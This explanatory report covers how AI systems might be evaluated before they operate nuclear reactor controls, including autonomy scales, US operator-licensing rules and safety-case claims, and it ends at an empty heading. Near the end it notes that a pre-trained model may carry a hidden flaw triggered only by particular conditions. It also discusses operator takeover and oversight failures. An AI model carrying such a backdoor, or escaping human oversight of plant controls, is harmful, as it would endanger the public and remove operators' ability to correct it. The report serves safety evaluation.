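# Evaluating autonomous operation of AI systems in nuclear power plant control and monitoring

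## How are nuclear plants controlled today, and where is AI used?

A nuclear power plant uses heat from a controlled chain reaction to make steam, which drives a turbine to generate electricity. Automatic equipment, licensed operators and written procedures together keep the reaction and its heat within limits. Plants have so far used artificial intelligence (AI) mainly for office work. In late 2026, US plants use it to search records, sort defect reports and help diagnose equipment, and the software cannot operate the controls. In autonomous operation, an AI system would itself choose and take actions on the plant, including in situations for which nobody had specified a response. The evidence needed to justify such a system depends on the plant it would run and the layers of protection that plant already has.

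### Changing a reactor's power

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus gives off heat and two or three new neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. Engineers describe the balance with a multiplication factor *k*, the number of fissions in one generation for each fission in the generation before. At *k* = 1 the power is steady. Reactivity measures the distance from that balance:

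ρ = (*k* − 1) / *k*

Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. To raise power, an operator or a controller adds a little reactivity, then brings it back to zero when power reaches the new level.

Operators control a reactor's power most directly with control rods, which contain materials that absorb neutrons. Inserting the rods into the core lowers reactivity, and withdrawing them raises it. Operators can also use the coolant. In most of the world's power reactors this is ordinary water, which also slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. In a pressurised water reactor, where the water stays liquid, operators dissolve boron in it to absorb neutrons. In a boiling water reactor, they can raise the power by speeding up the pumps, which sweeps steam bubbles out of the core and makes the water there denser. In both designs, hotter fuel and less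 dense water reduce reactivity, which tends to limit any rise in power.

Operators and ordinary machinery can keep up with changes in reactor power only because some neutrons are delayed. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds to a minute or so after fission, while the rest, called prompt neutrons, appear almost at once. If the added reactivity stays well below 0.65%, power changes over seconds or minutes. Above 0.65%, prompt neutrons alone sustain the growth in power, which is then far too fast for any operator to control. How much reactivity a controller can add, and how quickly, is therefore a safety question separate from the quality of its decisions.

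Other effects are slow. Xenon-135, a strong neutron absorber, builds up after a reduction in power and peaks some hours later, so a reduction made in the morning may affect the reactor during the next shift.

A trip, which is a rapid shutdown, drives all the rods in and stops the chain reaction within seconds. It does not stop the heat. The fragments of split nuclei go on decaying, and a standard approximation gives this decay heat as a share of the earlier power, *t* seconds after the trip of a reactor that had run for *T* seconds:

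P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

After a year at full power, a reactor's decay heat is about 6.4% of full power one second after the trip, about 1% an hour later and about 0.5% after a day. For a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat (roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity), this is about 190 megawatts at first and 14 megawatts a day later. Without cooling, it is enough to melt the core. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. Shutting the reactor down is the right response to many faults, but the core must still be cooled afterward.

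### The layers around the reactor

In normal operation the control system does most of the adjusting. It consists of many loops, each of which measures a quantity such as pressure or water level, compares it with a target and moves a valve, a pump or a rod to close the gap. A typical loop computes its output from the error *e*, the difference between target and measurement, as

*u* = *K*p *e* + *K*i ∫ *e* d*t*

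The proportional term responds to the present error, and the integral term responds to the error accumulated so far. An engineer chooses the two constants, and another engineer can check them on paper. Such a loop is automated in the sense that it follows fixed parameters, and it cannot detect that its target is wrong. Operators can switch most loops to manual control.

The protection system is separate equipment with a narrower job. It compares measurements with fixed limits (neutron level too high, coolant flow or pressure too low) and, when a value crosses one, trips the reactor or starts emergency cooling. A common arrangement has four channels, each with its own sensors, and acts when any two show a value past its limit, so one broken sensor can't block a necessary trip or cause a needless one. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core. Cutting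 the current drops them, so a loss of electricity also shuts the reactor down. Designers keep the logic simple so that it is easier to test thoroughly.

Operators in the control room supervise both systems, carry out startups and planned shutdowns, and handle anything the automatic equipment does not cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, also licenses each operator. Operators follow written procedures for normal running, for each alarm and for emergencies. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the crew misread the state of the plant and cut back emergency cooling that the core needed. The industry then rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms such as pressure, temperature and water level, so that a crew can protect the core before it knows what went wrong. AI diagnosis would therefore give operators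 a cause that their emergency procedures are designed to work without.

Nuclear engineers call the whole arrangement defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, distinguishes five levels:

| Level | Purpose | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good manufacture and maintenance |
| 2 | Catch and correct departures from normal operation | Control system, monitoring, operators |
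| 3 | Control the accidents that the design foresaw | Protection system, emergency cooling, emergency procedures |
| 4 | Limit severe accidents | Containment building, accident management |
| 5 | Limit harm from a release | Emergency response outside the plant |

An AI controller that replaced part of the control system would work at level 2, and its mistakes would make level 3 act more often. The levels protect against one another's failures only to the extent that they are independent. If they share a power supply, sensor or piece of software, a single fault in it can disable several levels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

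### Classing equipment by its importance to safety

Plants classify equipment by its role in safety, because not all of it needs the same scrutiny. Under US rules, equipment is "safety-related" only if it must keep working during and after the accidents assumed in the plant's design, in order to preserve the boundary that holds the reactor coolant, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit a release of radioactivity. The protection system is safety-related, but most of the control system is not, although a control system failure can start a sequence of events that the protection system has to stop.

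International practice uses more categories. The main standard for instruments and controls sorts functions into categories A, B and C, with A for those that play the main role in keeping the plant safe, and leaves the rest unclassified. The term "safety related" can mislead because IAEA documents have used it for equipment that matters to safety but is outside the safety systems, which is almost the reverse of the American usage.

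The higher a function's safety class, the more evidence a regulator expects and the more slowly the technology changes. US plants are still introducing ordinary digital electronics for safety-related functions. According to the *Power & Operations* page of Nuclear News, the NRC permitted Constellation Energy only in January 2026 to replace the analogue safety-related instruments and controls of its two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania with a digital system. A tool that searches documents, by contrast, performs no safety-classified function, which largely explains why plants use AI for that task.

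### The kinds of AI, and who uses them

"AI" at a nuclear plant can mean very different techniques. The longest established are models that use sensor data to detect faults. Such a model learns from records of healthy operation to predict each instrument's reading from the readings of the others. During operation, a persistent difference between the predicted and measured values suggests a problem such as a drifting sensor or a worn pump, often before the reading crosses an alarm limit. Because the model depends on its training records, it may flag a healthy plant in an unusual state as faulty, or miss a fault that was already present in the records.

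Related models are used for inspection and forecasting. The IAEA's *Enhancing Nuclear Power Production with Artificial Intelligence* reports that machine learning already screens metal tanks and pipes for cracks but does not replace human analysis. Blue Wave AI Labs worked with Constellation and Southern Nuclear on ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its heat output limits. The IAEA gave the three companies an innovation award for it, according to *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* in Nuclear News.

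Reinforcement learning produces something else, a controller. At each step the controller reads the state of the plant, picks an action such as a small rod movement, and receives a reward, a number that engineers have defined to be high when power is near its target and low when, say, a temperature approaches its limit. Training alters the controller so as to increase the expected total

E [ Σ γ^*t* *r*ₜ ]

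where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because this takes a great many trials, including bad ones, developers train in a simulator. The attraction is a controller that handles many inputs together and allows for slow effects like xenon. In exchange, engineers give up two constants that anyone can inspect for a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, whose behaviour depends on how faithful the simulator was and how well the reward captured what they wanted. None of the products now on offer to US plants that appear below is of this type, though an experiment in 2026 did let AI move a control device on a small research reactor.

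Language-model assistants are the newest use of AI in nuclear plants and have spread the fastest. A language model generates text by predicting which words come next, and by itself it can state falsehoods fluently, so plant assistants add a search step. Software converts each passage of the plant's or the industry's documents into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the passages closest to the user's question, and the model bases its answer on them. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* reports that Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, adopted such a system to cut document searches from hours to seconds, which is the utility's stated aim, not a measured result. The supplier, Atomic Canyon, announced the installation in November 2024, and World Nuclear News's *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant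 for US nuclear fleet* repeats the claim that it was the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear plant.

In August 2026 the same company released an assistant for the whole fleet, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), built with three industry bodies: the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Energy Institute (Atomic Canyon, 2026). One part answers questions from regulatory guides and industry standards. Another searches operating experience, the industry's shared record of past events, by meaning as well as by keyword. A troubleshooting assistant is in development, with a pilot planned for late 2026. World Nuclear News reports that the search models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC material. According to Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the assistant also draws on private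 industry information such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.

It is less clear how well the tool works. Atomic Canyon reports that users have begun to see benefits after a six-month pilot, but its announcement gives no error rates. Answers cite the source records, which helps only if users take the time to check them. When Robert Austin of EPRI presented the pilot to an NRC symposium in March 2026, his slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), carried a warning that all the screenshots showed unverified output. Nuclear News noted that standard tests for nuclear AI were still lacking in September 2025, when Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, agreed to work on some.

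The broadest account of the whole fleet is an October 2026 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article found that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. This count should be read with care, because NIVA's release to every US plant is enough to make the offer nearly universal, and accepting a search tool is a modest step. The article also repeats a figure of more than 65 US partners given by Nuclearn, a rival supplier, but that total includes companies such as NuScale Power, which is developing small reactors and does not run a fleet.

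Much of the work at a nuclear plant is paperwork. Staff write up every problem they find, from a cracked pavement to a fault in the reactor, and someone must judge how serious each one is and who should handle it. Nuclearn's software helps with sorting these reports, drafting, and finding how a plant solved similar problems before. Nuclearn's language models and NIVA's both work under human supervision and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", according to *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot.

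AI is still kept out of plant controls, but it is moving closer to operations. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines live sensor trends with maintenance history, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose alarms as they occur. The company says it is live at several plants and claims faster responses, but again gives no figures. Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, has taken a more cautious approach with its diagnostic tool, PRO-AID. The tool compares plant data with physics-based models to identify a fault. A symbolic program then sets out the reasoning in a fixed structure, and a language model explains the result to operators in plain language. Its developers say, in a release quoted by Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, that this structure eliminates invented answers by restricting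 the language model's output. It should at least make them rarer, but a mistaken diagnosis from the physics models would still reach the operators.

### Why developers want more autonomy

Existing plants face little pressure to give AI control. Nuclear News' *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) called for keeping human operation, though one of its experts described some use of AI in operations as a "natural progression". Demand is stronger among developers of small reactors, who want to reduce payroll costs.

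A nuclear plant employs more than 500 people, according to Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*. A 1,000-megawatt unit can spread their wages over a large output. At the same ratio of staff to power, a 5-megawatt reactor for a mine or an Arctic town would have two or three employees, but filling a single post around the clock takes at least four, since a week has 168 hours, and more once leave and training are counted. If two operators are always on duty and each costs 100 dollars an hour, they add 20 cents to the cost of a megawatt-hour at the large plant and 40 dollars at the small one. Remote customers who now burn diesel pay high prices and might accept the extra cost, but they would also have to find qualified people willing to live there.

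An autonomous reactor, or several reactors run remotely by one crew, would remove much of this cost. Remotely run reactors also need some autonomy, because they have to stay safe when the communication link fails. On a small isolated grid, the reactor must also follow swings in consumption if there is no other large power source to absorb them. The US government is backing the idea. The trade magazine POWER reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA are working on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

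This arithmetic is a reason to employ fewer operators, but not necessarily to use AI. Most of a plant's 500 employees work outside the control room, in maintenance, security, engineering and administration, and an AI controller would replace none of them. Small reactors are also easier to cool after they shut down. A reactor with 15 megawatts of heat gives off about 1 megawatt just after a trip and 70 kilowatts a day later, which some designs can release to the surrounding air or ground without pumps. If such a reactor can stay safe through most faults without intervention, conventional automation with a few fixed rules might run it well enough, and a developer who prefers a learning controller has to show what it adds.

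## When does an AI system stop advising and start acting?

A conventional control loop already acts on a plant without operator approval, so acting alone does not make a system autonomous. In 2024, Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues at the NRC, giving their personal views, distinguished automated from autonomous systems in *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities (Cybersecurity Licensing Activities)*. They describe an automated system as one that responds by itself according to fixed setpoints, parameters or scripts. An autonomous system decides and acts on the basis of many inputs, states and trends. A fully autonomous one would work for long periods without operators, cope with uncertainty and poor communications, and compensate for failures and learn from them. A passive safety system that shuts a reactor down without human help is still only automated, because it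 makes no decision. Argonne National Laboratory also bases the distinction on judgement, calling a machine autonomous if it reaches the decision and automated if it carries out the task that follows.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 defines an autonomous system differently, as one in which training on data determines both when it acts and what it does. A reactor trip is automated under both definitions, but they can classify other equipment differently. If engineers train a neural network to hold a water level and then freeze it, the network would be autonomous under the plan. It could count as automated under the definition by Kim and colleagues, since its parameters no longer change and it does only one thing. A hand-written program that weighs hundreds of measurements and plans a response would be automated under the plan but autonomous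 under Kim and colleagues' definition. An evaluator needs to know whether people wrote a system's rules, which determines whether anyone can check them by reading, and how much the system can choose, which determines how many situations the tests must cover.

### Scales of autonomy

Most descriptions use a scale between manual and autonomous operation. The best known in the nuclear field is in NUREG-0700, the NRC's guide for reviewing the displays and controls that operators use, in its 2020 revision:

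| Level | What the machine does | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Nothing | Perform every task |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform the others by hand |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Watch closely, approve actions, step in if needed |
| 4. Operation by exception | Runs by itself except in specified situations | Approve critical decisions, step in if needed |
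| 5. Autonomous operation | Runs entirely by itself; operators cannot normally disable it | Monitor, and act as backup where that is feasible and permitted |

Plant startup shows the difference between levels 3 and 4. Some new reactors start up by consent (level 3), where the automation completes one sequence, then waits for an operator to check the result and authorise the next. Under operation by exception (level 4), the automation would check its own work and continue, stopping only if it met something unexpected. A plant can also switch between levels while it runs. An operator may choose the new level, or the system may switch automatically in response to the crew's measured workload or a plant event. An automatic switch saves effort at a busy moment, but the crew may not notice it.

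Kim and colleagues object that the scale uses "automatic" and "autonomous" interchangeably. Level 5, for example, describes a system that operators cannot normally disable but can start by hand. That sounds much like a protection system, which is automated but not autonomous. They also note that the scale does not specify how existing automatic functions would vary from level to level. Agarwal (2023), in *Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, objects that the guide's design principles implicitly limit automation, above all for reactors in remote places. Alberti, Agarwal and three colleagues therefore proposed a six-level scale (0 to 5) that borrows from road vehicles and other industries.

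The Strategic Plan has its own scale, which it calls notional. At level 0 there is no AI. Level 1 covers AI that cannot affect the plant's safety, security or control, such as the document tools now in use. At level 2 the AI makes recommendations that could affect them, which a human vets and carries out. At level 3 the AI decides and operates under human oversight, and at level 4 it does so without relying on human oversight. Unlike NUREG-0700, this scale accounts for what a mistake could affect, and it has a separate level for advice.

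Level numbers are not equivalent across scales. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) proposes six levels for software that displays operating procedures and, at the higher levels, executes them. The table below places four arrangements on three of the scales, though some of the matches are approximate.

| Arrangement | NUREG-0700 | NRC Strategic Plan | Choi and Kim |
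|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends, operator acts | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| AI acts after approval | 3 | Between 2 and 3 | 4 |
| AI acts unless stopped | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| AI acts alone, operator may intervene | 5 | 3, or 4 if safety does not depend on the operator | 6 |

Depending on the scale, a supplier who offers a "level 3" system could mean one that only recommends, one that waits for approval, or one that decides and operates under supervision. Operation by consent does not fit properly into the Strategic Plan's scale, where either the human carries out the action or the machine makes the decision. The scales also put the important threshold in different places. Choi and Kim put it between their levels 3 and 4, where the software first gains the power to act. They report that Alberti and colleagues also put it between levels 3 and 4, but on a different scale and based on an idea from self-driving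 cars. On that scale, the threshold is the point at which the machine takes over from the human as the fallback when something goes wrong. EPRI warns that a higher score on its own scale does not necessarily mean a system is closer to full automation.

Even "by exception" has two meanings. In NUREG-0700's startup example, the machine stops when something unusual happens. In Choi and Kim's version, it announces its next action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time. In a sudden fault, the first machine would hand control to the operator, while the second would respond to the fault itself unless the operator intervened.

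### A level for each task

A single number also can't show that a system may do some parts of a job alone and leave others to people. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a grid that sets the levels of autonomy against four tasks from a model of decision-making by the US military strategist John Boyd: observe (gather data), orient (work out what the data mean), decide (choose a response) and act (carry it out). Each task gets its own level. A system might observe autonomously, share the orienting with the crew, decide by exception and act by consent. Kim and colleagues offer the grid as a template for discussion and illustrate it with a security robot that finds an unlocked cabinet. Giving each task its own level is an old idea in automation research and is still in use. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide the decision steps of control-room operators by level in a similar way.

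A feedwater fault shows what the grid adds. In a pressurised water reactor, feedwater pumps supply the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. Take a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat and has two such pumps. At full power it boils about 1,650 kilograms of water a second. One pump fails, and the other can supply only 60% of the flow, so the steam generators lose 660 kilograms a second. If they hold 60 tonnes between the normal level and the low-level limit, the protection system trips the reactor after about 90 seconds. (The 60% and the 60 tonnes are round figures for illustration.)

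Cutting power to 60% would restore the balance and avoid the trip. If power can fall by one percentage point a second, the cut takes 40 seconds, and the shortfall shrinks to nothing over that time, which costs ½ × 660 × 40 = 13,200 kilograms of water. The longest possible delay before the cut begins is then

*t* = (60,000 − 13,200) / 660 ≈ 71 seconds

If the AI needs 10 seconds to detect and diagnose the fault, the operators have about a minute. If the remaining pump supplied only half the flow, the calculated limit would be 48 seconds, and the operators would have less than 40.

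The AI's role in this fault can grow in five steps:

| What the AI does | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the falling flow | Autonomous | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| Diagnoses a failed pump | Autonomous | Autonomous | Manual | Manual |
| Recommends cutting power to 60% | Autonomous | Autonomous | Shared | Manual |
| Cuts power after consent | Autonomous | Autonomous | By consent | By consent |
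| Cuts power unless stopped | Autonomous | Autonomous | By exception | By exception |

In the first three rows, the AI only advises, and an operator has to operate the controls before the plant changes. In the fourth, the AI lowers the turbine's output and inserts control rods once an operator approves. In the last, it announces the power reduction, waits perhaps 20 seconds and begins. If the crew is busy with something else and doesn't respond, the system in the fourth row does nothing and the reactor trips, while the system in the last row reduces power whether or not its diagnosis was right.

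Many plants already handle this fault with a runback, a fixed rule that cuts power to a preset level when a feedwater pump trips. It acts without operator consent, so it would rank at least as high on NUREG-0700's scale as the AI in the last row, although it is much simpler and easier to check. A developer would have to justify the AI by the faults that the rule does not cover, such as a gradual loss of pump flow, but an AI is also more likely to misread those faults.

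Kim and colleagues recommend that, for the foreseeable future, humans stay involved in or oversee safety-related decisions and actions. They count operation by exception as oversight, so their position excludes only the fully autonomous column of the grid. Normal feedwater control is not usually safety-related, so the recommendation would not rule out any of the five steps.

### The legal line in the United States

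The NRC's rules draw the line at manipulating the controls. Section 50.54(i) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in mid-2026 in the government's online edition (the eCFR), bars a plant's owner from letting anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate them. It makes exceptions for students on research reactors, trainees and people loading fuel, all under supervision. The eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* defines "controls" narrowly in section 55.4, as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor", which clearly includes control rods.

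Section 50.54(j) allows people to operate other equipment that may affect reactivity or power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. Feedwater and turbine valves are natural examples, because adjusting either can cool the water in the reactor and so raise reactivity. Section 50.54(k) requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever the plant is running.

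An AI that only flags, diagnoses or recommends manipulates nothing, so neither (i) nor (j) restricts it. An AI that lowers the turbine's output after an operator approves fits the wording of (j) fairly well. Control rods are a harder case because (i) requires a licence and doesn't mention consent. Part 55 licenses only individuals, who must pass an examination and see a doctor every two years. Yet many reactors already have automatic rod control, so the rule cannot forbid every movement by a machine. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the operator who switches on the automatic mode as the person manipulating the controls, through equipment whose response is known in advance. This reading becomes weaker as the equipment makes more of the decisions, and the text doesn't specify when it fails.

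Cutting power unless the operator objects is also doubtful under (j). An announcement gives the operator knowledge, but a failure to object within 20 seconds is not obviously consent. A plant might argue that the crew consented in advance by switching the system on, but that would stretch the meaning of "consent" considerably. For plants licensed under the newer Part 53, the eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* calls for monitoring by an operator rather than the consent required by 50.54(j).

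### Advice that works like action

Legally, then, the AI in the feedwater example begins to act at the fourth step, but its practical control over the plant may begin earlier. An operator with a minute to respond can compare the recommendation with the water level and the pump's speed before cutting power. With ten seconds, the same operator can only follow the advice or ignore it, and if the crew usually follows it, the AI has in effect made the decision.

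More time does not help if the crew has nothing to check the AI's advice against. NUREG-0700 recommends that operators be able to request the basis for automation's actions and recommendations. An explanation may expose a mistake, but it comes from the same system as the advice and may repeat the same false reading. A separate gauge is a better check. If the AI infers a fault from a faint pattern across fifty sensors, there may be no separate gauge that can confirm it, and the operator's approval then adds little protection.

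An AI that filters information can have even more influence without operating any controls. During a fault, hundreds of alarms may sound, and a tool that ranks them and hides the less important ones would help the crew. On the grid, this tool counts only as observing and orienting. But if it hides the one alarm that matters, the crew won't know there is a decision to make, so requiring their consent won't help.

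The opposite case is an AI that acts within a narrow range. Suppose a controller may move one rod, and a mechanical stop limits the rod's total effect on reactivity to 0.02%, about a thirtieth of the 0.65% threshold set by the delayed neutrons. The worst it can do is shift power slightly, and an operator can undo the change. If the crew at Three Mile Island had asked an AI adviser whether the core had enough water, and it had confirmed their misreading, it would have done far more harm than this controller could. The limit on the controller has to come from something outside the AI. Some actions also can't be reversed quickly. After a deep power cut, xenon may delay the return to full power, even if the cut was a mistake that the crew noticed at once.

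The law still has good reason to draw the line between advising and acting at the controls, because an inspector can trace the cables and confirm that an advisory system has no path to a valve or a rod. Inspecting the equipment cannot show how far a crew has come to depend on advice, and experiments on that reliance apply only to the crews and tools that took part. But a safety evaluation should give the label "advisory" very little weight. It is better to start with what would happen if the AI were wrong and nobody corrected it in time.

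### New evidence at each step

An AI that flags low flow should be tested on data it did not see in training, to measure how many real losses of flow it catches, how early it catches them, and how often it raises a false alarm. If it also names a cause, the tests need different faults that produce similar readings. A failed pump, a closing valve and a broken flow sensor can all produce the same falling reading, but a broken sensor is no reason to cut power. The tests also need faults that were not in the training data, for which the AI should report that the cause is unknown. NUREG-0700 suggests a green, yellow or red code to show operators how closely current conditions match those for which the automation was designed. A developer can provide such a code only after establishing the system's operating envelope and showing that the system can detect when it has left that envelope.

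When the system recommends an action, the developer also has to show that the action is safe from the plant's present state, even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Simulator trials should show that crews do better with the advice than without it, because a high score for the AI alone does not establish this.

When an AI system acts after the operator consents, the evaluation must also cover its connection to the plant. The system must carry out exactly what the operator approved, and withdraw its proposal if conditions change while the operator is reading it. If its computer fails halfway through a power reduction, at 80% power, the plant must be left in a safe state. The connection also gives an intruder a route to the equipment, which an advisory system with no output to the controls would not. Choi and Kim call for more extensive testing with operators from this step onward, because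 monitoring automated functions and taking over from them can add to the crew's work.

An AI's error rate matters much more when it acts unless stopped than when it needs consent. Suppose a crew examines 70% of the AI's proposals in time, approves all the correct ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. If the AI needs consent, 7% of its wrong proposals go ahead (0.7 × 0.1). If it acts unless stopped, the 30% that nobody examined also go ahead, for a total of 37%, about five times as many. But all the correct cuts in reactor power happen too, whereas with a consent requirement 30% of them would not be approved in time and the reactor would trip. Which arrangement is safer depends on how often the AI is wrong and on whether a needless cut is worse than a trip, so a developer needs figures for both.

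Stopping the AI hands control to the operator. An operator who halts the power reduction at 80% takes over a plant with only enough feedwater for 60% and must finish the reduction by hand. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, treat acceptable risk in such transfers as the essential criterion for high automation. They assume that the AI itself is suitable, which is a large assumption, but their concern also applies to automation without AI. They cite a 2010 event at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, when a transfer of rod control from automatic to manual was not properly completed and power rose too high within about 40 seconds. Handover tests therefore have to start at difficult moments, when the AI is partway through an action and the operator is busy with something else.

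Full autonomy would remove the operator as a fallback, and there is little guidance on how to review it. NUREG-0700 has specific guidelines for levels 2 to 4, but only its general guidelines apply to level 5. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, a fully autonomous system should adapt to situations it was not programmed or trained for, which makes review harder because no list of test cases can cover them. A developer could make the smaller claim that the system works within a stated operating envelope, detects when it is about to leave that envelope, and can then bring the reactor to a safe state without help.

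## What must an evaluation establish?

A developer who says that an AI system works within a stated operating envelope and leaves the reactor safe at the edge of it is making several claims, and each needs its own evidence. Engineers set out such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, expects a safety case to show that the plant's owner has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) applies the same test to AI. US applicants submit a safety analysis report instead, but a reviewer can look for the same chain of claims and evidence in it.

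### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a top claim about the plant. The developer repeatedly divides it into narrower claims until an inspection, calculation or test can settle each one. The developer also gives an argument for why the narrower claims together make the broader one true.

The argument linking the lower claims to the top claim is easy to overlook. Suppose the top claim is that an AI controller cannot overfill a tank. This rests on two claims, that a float valve closes the inlet pipe when the water is 2 metres deep and that the valve can stay closed against the pump's pressure. A test supports the first claim, and a calculation supports the second. The argument assumes that water can enter only through that pipe. If a second pipe feeds the tank, the top claim is false even though both pieces of evidence are sound.

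Much of the safety argument for conventional software is based on its design. Engineers write down what the program must do, then trace each requirement to the code that meets it. Nobody can do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from its training data. If the developers could specify the right output for every input, they could usually write an ordinary program instead. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications. The safety case therefore has to rest mostly on the equipment and people around the AI.

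Adelard describes three ways to argue this. The plant may tolerate the AI's failures, other equipment or people may stop those failures from causing harm, or the AI may remove more risk than it adds. A developer can use different arguments for different failures. The third is probably the hardest to make, because it needs an estimate of how often the AI fails, which the developer has trouble establishing.

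### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Suppose a controller chooses the right rod movement in 99.9% of test cases. If it makes one decision a second, it makes 86,400 a day, and about 86 of them will be wrong. The score is the same whether these errors are scattered through the day or come in a row. Scattered errors do little harm, because the next decision corrects each one, but 86 in a row would move the rod the wrong way for nearly a minute and a half.

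The score also depends on what the test contains. If one test case in a thousand involves a failed sensor, the controller could get every such case wrong and still score 99.9%. Developers often make the test set by holding back part of the data they collected for training, so any gap in the training data is likely to appear in the test set too. An evaluator also cannot safely infer how the controller will behave between test cases. Adelard notes that a trained model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so correct behaviour at 49% and 51% power does not establish correct behaviour at 50%.

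Above all, a benchmark score measures only the model. It doesn't measure what a wrong movement would do to the reactor, or whether anything would stop it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by Boring at Idaho National Laboratory, treats benchmarking of language models as one activity alongside verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. A benchmark result can support a narrow claim, such as the share of leaks that a monitor detects, once engineers have worked out what share the plant needs it to detect.

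### Seven claims for an AI that acts

An evaluation of an AI that acts on a plant must establish at least seven claims that support the top-level claim. How much evidence each claim requires depends on the AI's function, safety class and level of autonomy. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) reached this conclusion for the United States in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

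The developer must first define the AI's function and its operating envelope. The definition should give the range of every measurement, the combinations of values that can occur, and the equipment that has to be working. It should also include how often each condition occurs, because a trained model tends to do best on the conditions most common in its data. "Optimises reactor power" is too vague a function to test, and defining the envelope as "the conditions in the training data" is little better, because those data may have gaps that nobody has identified.

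Within that envelope, the AI has to keep the plant inside its limits. The evidence should come from tests of the AI and the plant together, with noisy sensors, worn valves and starting points in the corners of the envelope. If the tests use a simulator, the developer also needs measurements from the real plant to show that the simulator is accurate enough. A successful demonstration under ordinary conditions does not count as evidence. A high average reward at the end of reinforcement learning does not count either, because many good runs can hide a bad one.

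The system must also detect when it is outside the envelope and fall back to a safe state. A simple program can check that each reading is in range, but it can miss an unfamiliar combination of normal readings. Researchers have methods for detecting such combinations, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on them. It also warns that the confidence value some models attach to their outputs is not the probability that the output is right. Tests that push the plant across each boundary and follow it to the safe state provide better evidence. The choice of safe state needs its own justification. For example, freezing every valve is safe only if the plant can stay as it is.

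Some failures will happen inside the envelope, so something has to detect them and limit their effects. A mechanical stop, a cap on speed or a short conventional program can set the limit, and the developer then has to show that every action the limit allows is safe. Testing without failures is not enough to show this. Tighter limits make it easier to prove but remove some of the benefit of using AI.

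If the safety case relies on people taking over, it needs timed trials with real crews, and the slowest crews matter more than the average. Having a manual switch or a rule that an operator must supervise does not show that anyone will take over in time. The Canadian, British and US regulators warn in a 2024 paper, quoted by Adelard, that people may stop monitoring a system because it usually works.

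To show that a system resists tampering, evaluators must inspect every route by which someone could alter the readings, the model or its commands, and then try to break in. Accuracy tests on data that nobody has tampered with do not show this. A model built on another company's pre-trained model may contain a hidden flaw that appears only under particular conditions, and ordinary tests could easily miss it.

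Finally, the system in service must remain the same as the one tested. Engineers can often show that a repair to conventional software affects only one part of the program, but retraining a model can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the repair. Even the order of the training examples can make a difference. The developer therefore needs to keep a record that identifies the installed model exactly, and to repeat all the tests after any retraining. A change to the plant can also make the old tests irrelevant, even if the model stays the same. Adelard sees a case for using a model that keeps learning in service only where the plant could tolerate anything the model might learn to do.

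### One control rod

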